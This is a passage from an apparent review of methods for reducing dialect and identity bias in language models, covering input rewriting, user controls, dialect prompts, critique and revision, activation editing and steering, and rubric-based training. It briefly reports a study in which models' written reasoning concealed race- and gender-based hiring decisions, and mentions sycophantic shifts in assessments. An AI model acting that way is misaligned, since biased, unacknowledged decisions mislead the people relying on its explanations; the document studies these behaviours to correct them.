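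A rewriting layer could easily remove local features that people want, and it could also cause misunderstandings. Oh and colleagues point out that a British user who orders "red pants" wants underwear, while an American wants trousers. If the software has changed "colour" to "color" and "flat" to "apartment", the model has lost its best clues about which one to buy.

The software could instead send a setting such as "British vocabulary" with the rewritten question. For users who want replies in African American English (AAE), it could write the answer first and add the dialect in a separate step, as in *Finding A Voice* (2025). Identity-Robust Generation (IRG) handles style in much the same way.

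### Who has to adapt

The main objection to standardizing is that it blames the dialect for the model's failure to understand it. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) describes a common belief that the English of powerful groups is more correct than other varieties. Linguists reject this belief because every variety can express whatever its speakers need. Software that translates African American English into standard English before a model reads it builds the same belief into a product. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) objects that such translation erases the dialect and leaves the model's bias in place.

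Standardizing also doesn't affect everyone equally. Kou and colleagues examined ten open model lineages at the stage when developers train them on preferred replies. After adjusting for how likely each reply already was, they found that in all ten, this training favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling, such as "colour", over matching African American English or Singlish.

However, many speakers of African American English already change how they talk so that software will understand them. Sandoval and colleagues cite research on this "invisible labor" and the frustration it causes. A hidden translation would do that work for them. A user could write "he be working" without thinking about how a model will interpret it, and the sentence wouldn't be marked as an error.

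This is a good defence of hidden rewriting when the translation is accurate. An inaccurate translation still disadvantages the speaker, who may go back to writing standard English after several odd answers. The defence also doesn't apply to letters and emails, where the software changes how other people see the writer.

Hidden translation could also prolong the underlying problem. If AAE speakers get decent answers, developers have less reason to teach their models AAE. And if developers train new models on the rewritten messages, the training data will contain even less AAE. In the preference data for OLMo 2, an open model, only 0.81% of prompts contain dialect features that Kou and colleagues' software recognizes. Developers could avoid this further loss by training on the original messages of users who consent.

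### Telling users and letting them choose

Users can't object to a rewrite they don't know about, so a product should at least tell them that it changes their messages and why. It should also let them see the version the model received. If the product changed "he be working" to "he is working", the user would notice the mistake at once.

Showing every rewrite above the answer would be a mistake, however, because people who already resent a spell-checker's red underlining would see it as one more correction. A link to the rewritten question would let people check it without having to see it every time. But when the software rewrites a draft, it should highlight every change before the user sends the text, because the recipient will read it as the user's own words.

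Users should also be able to turn rewriting off, preferably with separate settings for questions and drafts. Someone might accept a hidden translation of a medical question but want a birthday message left alone. If turning rewriting off makes answers less accurate, developers should tell users. The model doesn't need to receive the user's choice of setting, since that could itself become an identity cue.

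There is little evidence on how people would use such controls. Sandoval and colleagues asked about the language of a chatbot's output, not about changes to the user's message, and their participants responded to imagined situations. Navneet and colleagues recommend a "keep my phrasing" option, turned on by default, but didn't test one. In the trial of the privacy editor IntentAnony, raters judged the edited posts, so we don't know which edits the original writers would have accepted.

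A developer could test the controls by randomly giving some users a hidden rewrite and others one they can inspect and reject. Because users know what they meant, their rejections would help estimate how often the software changes the meaning. Some users would reject an accurate rewrite because it didn't sound like them, so the developer would also need to ask why they rejected it.

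## Methods that leave the user's words intact

Developers can leave the user's message unchanged and instead change how the model responds to it. Researchers have tried giving the model instructions, adding a second check of its draft, editing its internal activity, and training it further. All of these methods avoid the risk of a bad rewrite. Editing internal activity works well against bias in résumé screening, but there is less evidence that any of the methods gives dialect speakers more accurate answers.

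### Instructions about dialect

The easiest method is to add a sentence or two to the prompt. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A language model rewrote the questions in African American English (AAE) using 11 grammar rules. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then answered both versions under several instructions. One addressed recognizing the dialect, another supplied cultural and historical context, and a third told the model to answer as an expert teacher of the subject.

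| Instruction | GPT-4, standard English (%) | GPT-4, AAE (%) | GPT-3.5, standard English (%) | GPT-3.5, AAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 71.8 | 66.2 | 59.4 |
| Recognize the dialect | 81.7 | 74.8 | 65.7 | 61.4 |
| Cultural context | 81.9 | 74.5 | 65.9 | 61.2 |
| Expert teacher | 83.8 | 75.9 | 67.8 | 62.9 |
| Several combined | 83.6 | 78.8 | 67.1 | 64.2 |

The dialect-recognition prompt raised accuracy in AAE by 2 to 3 points and lowered it by less than a point in standard English. That loss may be chance, since the margins of error for single subject areas in the same study were about two points. The teacher prompt did better in both varieties, and combining several instructions closed more than half of the gap for both models.

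Some of the gap may come from the conversion to AAE, and no instruction could close that part. When Zhou and colleagues converted the AAE questions back into standard English, 93.7% had the same meaning as the originals. Both models are also old. The much newer GPT-5.5 loses only about 3 points in AAE, so it has less to gain from an instruction.

GPT-4's explanations were easier to read when the question was in AAE, scoring 48.5 on a 100-point reading-ease scale, compared with 40.5 for standard English. Another instruction, about readability, narrowed this difference from 8.0 points to 2.7, but mostly by making the explanations for AAE speakers harder to read, which isn't obviously better for anyone.

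### Checking the answer for stereotypes

An instruction that helps one model can make another worse. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) repeated part of Hofmann and colleagues' work on dialect stereotypes with 15 pairs of sentences. They asked three models to describe each writer in eight ways, for example by choosing adjectives or a job. With no special instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "janitor" over "software engineer" for 14 of the 15 AAE sentences and 8 of the 15 standard English ones.

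A language model then scored every answer for bias from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average score was for AAE, so a positive number means more bias against AAE speakers.

| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Act as an unbiased analyst | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Check step by step for bias | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
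| Critique and revision | 0.38 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

Both instructions improved Claude's results but widened Llama's gap between standard English and AAE writers. When told to check its reasoning for bias, Llama trusted 14 of the 15 standard English writers with an important task but only 2 of the 15 AAE writers, compared with 11 and 7 without the instruction. Some of Claude's improvement came from refusing to choose adjectives or names. Refusing is sensible when the request is to judge a stranger from one sentence, but it wouldn't help someone with an ordinary question.

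In critique and revision, the first model call writes an answer, the second flags anything the text doesn't support, and the third rewrites the answer. This method gave the smallest gap for all three models. But each average covers at most 120 answers with widely varying scores, so the difference between 0.38 and 0.67 for Claude could easily be due to chance. The advantage is clearer for Llama. Ullasci and colleagues also warn that the judge may be biased by the same stereotypes it was scoring.

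A critic that looks for stereotypes won't catch every error that dialect causes. When GPT-4o misread "you gon' write a python function", it gave a wrong answer that contained no stereotype. To catch such errors, the critic would have to compare the answer with the question, as the dialect agent did in Klisura and colleagues' test on privacy policies.

### When anti-bias instructions fail in hiring

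Instructions that work in a simple test can also fail in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide whether to interview applicants for IT jobs, using real résumés with only the names and pronouns changed. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, and in short prompts these kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

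The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

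Removing the passages that praise diversity from Meta's careers page left gaps of about the same size, so those passages don't seem to explain the gaps. One of the four instructions also prohibited discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups, so the models weren't simply following an ambiguous request for fairness.

Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding made the racial gap disappear, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the name and pronouns, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. It accepted "Tamika Williams" because her military IT experience was transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience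 was military.

### Removing a race or gender direction

Karvonen and Marks got much better results by editing the model's internal activity. At each layer, a model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, the coordinates of a point in space. If texts with Black names and texts with White names tend to lie in different places, the line between the two groups' average points gives a race direction.

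To find the direction for race, the researchers ran each model on short invented scenarios that differed in the person's race. They averaged the model's internal activity for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They then divided each number in the difference by how much it usually varies, so that a few very large numbers wouldn't dominate, and scaled the result to length 1 to get the direction $\mathbf{u}$. They did the same for gender.

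The edit moves every text to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u} - b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the original activity, $\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u}$ is its position along the race direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. Suppose the average is 2 for texts with Black names and 6 for texts with White names, so $b = 4$. If one résumé is at 3 and another at 5.5, the edit moves both to 4 and leaves everything at right angles to the race direction unchanged. The method applies the same edit for race and gender in every layer and for every piece of text.

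The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. The directions came from invented scenarios, but they also worked on real résumés and in prompts for different companies. This is good evidence that the edit, unlike the instructions, doesn't depend on the exact wording of a prompt.

The edit also worked on anonymized résumés. The researchers added one line to each, saying that the applicant was active in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this preference.

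A college can suggest prestige as well as race, but the edit used a race direction from scenarios unrelated to these colleges. Its success suggests that the models were responding largely to race. Deleting the college would also remove the bias, but the employer would lose a legitimate part of the résumé.

The edit had side effects in some models. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In the realistic prompts, Gemma 3 12B also accepted many more applicants, 67.0% instead of 53.5%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But closing a gap between two groups of equal size by raising the lower group's acceptance rate increases the average by only half the gap, so gaps of up to 12 points can't easily explain a rise of 13.5 points.

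The test covered only Black and White applicants, men and women, and yes-or-no decisions. Reducing bias in open conversation may be harder. When Neplenbroek and colleagues pushed models' internal activity towards "no information" about the user, stories and recommendations became more stereotyped. Sun, Mao and colleagues instead reduced bias by making a model more likely to recognize race.

### Steering towards African American English

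*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) uses a similar technique for dialect, but it adds a direction, whereas the hiring study removed one. Its main test gives a model the start of a tweet and two ways to finish it. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six open models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest preference for standard English.

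The researchers started with tweets from accounts that an earlier project had linked to African American users. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into standard English and then back into African American English (AAE), which produced 17,479 sets of three versions. Three native AAE speakers checked 2,000 of the sets. They agreed with one another in 91.3% of cases on whether the meaning had survived, but this figure doesn't show how many translations were good.

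The third version helps separate the effect of dialect from translation errors. If a model labels an AAE tweet as positive and its standard English version as negative, either the dialect changed the label or the translation changed the meaning. The researchers therefore kept only tweets that got the same label before and after the round trip, and whose final AAE version sounded natural to the native speakers. They then measured how often the standard English version got that label too:

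$$\text{cDGI} = P(y_{\text{AAE}} = y_{\text{standard}} \mid y_{\text{AAE}} = y_{\text{back}})$$

The three $y$ terms are the labels for the original tweet, its standard English version and the version translated back into AAE. A score of 1 would mean that changing the dialect never changed the label. The six models' scores ranged from 0.525 (Llama 3.1 70B) to 0.866 (Gemma 3 27B).

The measure works less well for a model with unstable labels, because two AAE versions can get the same label by luck. The paper's figures imply that Gemma gave the two AAE versions the same label about 95% of the time, and gave the AAE and standard English versions the same label 85% of the time, so dialect clearly mattered. For Llama, the two rates were about 50% and 47%. Almost any rewording seems to change Llama's label, so little of its low score is clearly due to dialect.

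To steer a model, the researchers compared its internal activity on 7,000 pairs of AAE and standard English texts and averaged the differences. This gives a dialect direction for each layer. To choose where to add it, they scrambled the model's representation of the AAE words, then restored the original activity one layer at a time. They picked the four layers where restoring it did most to bring back the preference for AAE. The steering formula is

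$$\mathbf{h}'_l = \mathbf{h}_l + \beta\, w_l\, \mathbf{v}_l$$

where $\mathbf{h}_l$ is the activity in layer $l$, $\mathbf{v}_l$ is the direction from standard English to AAE, $w_l$ is that layer's share of the total push, and $\beta$ is the overall strength. At $\beta = 0$, the model is unchanged. Too strong a push damages standard English. At full strength, Phi-4 matched standard English openings with standard English endings only 68% of the time, down from 89%, so the researchers used a lower setting.

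The next table shows how often each model chose the ending in the same dialect as the opening. "Examples" means four worked examples in the prompt, and "extra training" means fine-tuning a small set of added weights on matching endings.

| Model | AAE, unchanged (%) | AAE, examples (%) | AAE, extra training (%) | AAE, steering (%) | Standard English, unchanged (%) | Standard English, steering (%) |
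|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 58.3 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| Phi-3 | 32.6 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 56.9 | 79.7 | 78.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5 | 36.3 | 41.6 | 50.1 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 43.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 | 66.2 | 75.5 | 72.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.9 | 48.4 | 51.8 | 61.0 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3 | 48.1 | 53.7 | 65.4 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

Steering worked best for every model and made sentiment labels more consistent, raising cDGI by 0.04 to 0.10. A fourth method, which gives the opening more weight as the model writes, helped less than extra training. In a blind comparison of 200 generated endings, the three AAE speakers, who were members of the research team, judged the steered version a better match for the dialect 73.0% of the time and the unsteered version 9.8% of the time. They found the AAE exaggerated in 5.1% of the steered endings, compared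 with 35.2% of the unsteered ones.

The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. In the study's initial audit, the unsteered Gemma chose the AAE ending 63.4% of the time, more than it did after steering in the later test. The paper warns that the two tests used different sets of tweets, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a 20-point difference. The comparison between methods is more reliable because they were all tested on the same items.

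A model can match a user's dialect and still answer incorrectly. The study found no clear loss of general ability on ordinary MMLU and maths questions, but it didn't test whether steering helps with questions in AAE. Many AAE speakers also prefer replies in standard English. Steering therefore makes most sense when a model is continuing or editing something the user wrote, where switching to standard English would change the user's voice.

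### Using the rewrite only in training

A developer can also remove identity cues during training and leave them in place when people use the model. *From Constitutions to Control* (September 2026) does this as part of a broader training system. It turns Anthropic's constitution, a public statement of how its Claude models should behave, into 329 behaviours and scores each one separately. One score measures whether the user's identity changes the answer.

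A grader scores that behaviour by comparing the model's answer with the answer a fresh copy gives to the user's message rewritten without the irrelevant identity cues. The score is 0 if the two answers have the same substance, 1 if only the emphasis differs, 2 if a rating or the depth of help changes, 3 if the recommendation changes, and 4 if almost nothing matches. One comparison can't separate bias from random variation, so the method relies on averaging over many.

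The reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its scores:

$$r = \sum_i \beta_i\, \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score for behaviour $i$ and $\beta_i$ is its weight. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 3 and differences due to identity have a weight of −2. An answer that scores 4 for accuracy and 3 for such differences totals 12 − 6 = 6. A slightly less accurate answer that scores 3 and 0 totals 9, so the system selects it. The developer then trains the model on the selected answers, and the trained model reads users' original messages.

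The best evidence that this works concerns flattery. The researchers used the same kind of comparison to penalize models for changing their assessment of a poem or a mathematical solution when the user said they liked or disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced this tendency in all three models they trained, even for arguments, which they had left out of the training. They don't report a similar test in which they raised the penalty for differences due to identity.

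The researchers tested whether biased training data would make a model biased. The models chose between two jobs for a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers altered some of the preference data to favour the stereotypical choice. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the models they trained, while the rubric-based reward passed on very little. The rubric records that gender changed an answer but not which gender benefited, so it cannot directly reward the stereotype.

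That result doesn't show that the identity-free rewrites reduce bias, because the ordinary reward models didn't use a rubric. The comparison also favours the rubric, because its weights came from 200 altered job preferences plus unaltered data from three other tasks, while the ordinary reward models trained on 400 altered job preferences.

A poor rewrite can still do harm in this design. If the rewriting model regularly deleted users' mentions of warfarin, the fresh copy would recommend ibuprofen, and the grader would penalize the original answer for warning against it. Training could then teach the model to ignore warfarin. But the developer can inspect the rewrites before training, which they can't do when software rewrites each message as it arrives.

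### How the methods compare

The next table compares these methods with deleting stated cues. Its entries on delay are based on how each method works, not on measured times.

| Method | Needs access to weights | Added delay | Unstated cues and proxies | Facts needed for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting stated cues | No | At least one extra model call | Mostly remain | Lost if the relevance check fails |
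| Dialect-aware prompt | No | A slightly longer prompt | Dialect | Stay in the message |
| Critique and revision | No | Two extra model calls | Dialect stereotypes | Stay in the message, but a revision could drop a warning |
| Editing race and gender directions | Yes | A small calculation in every layer | Names and colleges | Stay in the message, but the model may make less use of sex or race |
| Steering towards AAE | Yes | A small calculation in four layers | Dialect | Stay in the message |
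| Training with identity-free rewrites | Yes | None | Any cue the rewriter can remove | Stay in the message, unless training teaches the model to ignore them |

The main practical obstacle to editing a model is getting access to its weights. Karvonen and Marks found the hiring bias in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could test their edit only on open models. A company that uses a closed model can only use prompts, critique or changes to the input. Of these, only deleting identity cues from the input can make two requests identical, so it is the most dependable way to stop a user's stated religion from affecting the answer to a question about overtime.

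For dialect, giving the answering model an instruction is a safer first step than translating the input, because the model still sees the user's own sentence even if the instruction doesn't help. But the instruction should avoid labelling the user, since Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect made models judge AAE tweets more harshly.

Editing internal activity may be harder for other unstated cues, such as register. A race direction comes from comparing texts that differ in little besides race, but Van Koevering and Field warn that register is entangled with other features of a request. A direction found by comparing hedged and direct requests might therefore also capture politeness or length, and removing it could change more than the developer intended.

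A model may be unable to use what a user says about their identity even when the words are left intact. The recommended dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem is lower for women than for men. If a woman asks how much to take, a model with its gender direction fixed at the midpoint might give her the dose for men, even though her message says she is a woman. A developer could turn the edit off for medical questions, but that would require the same check for when identity matters that identity-blind middleware needs.
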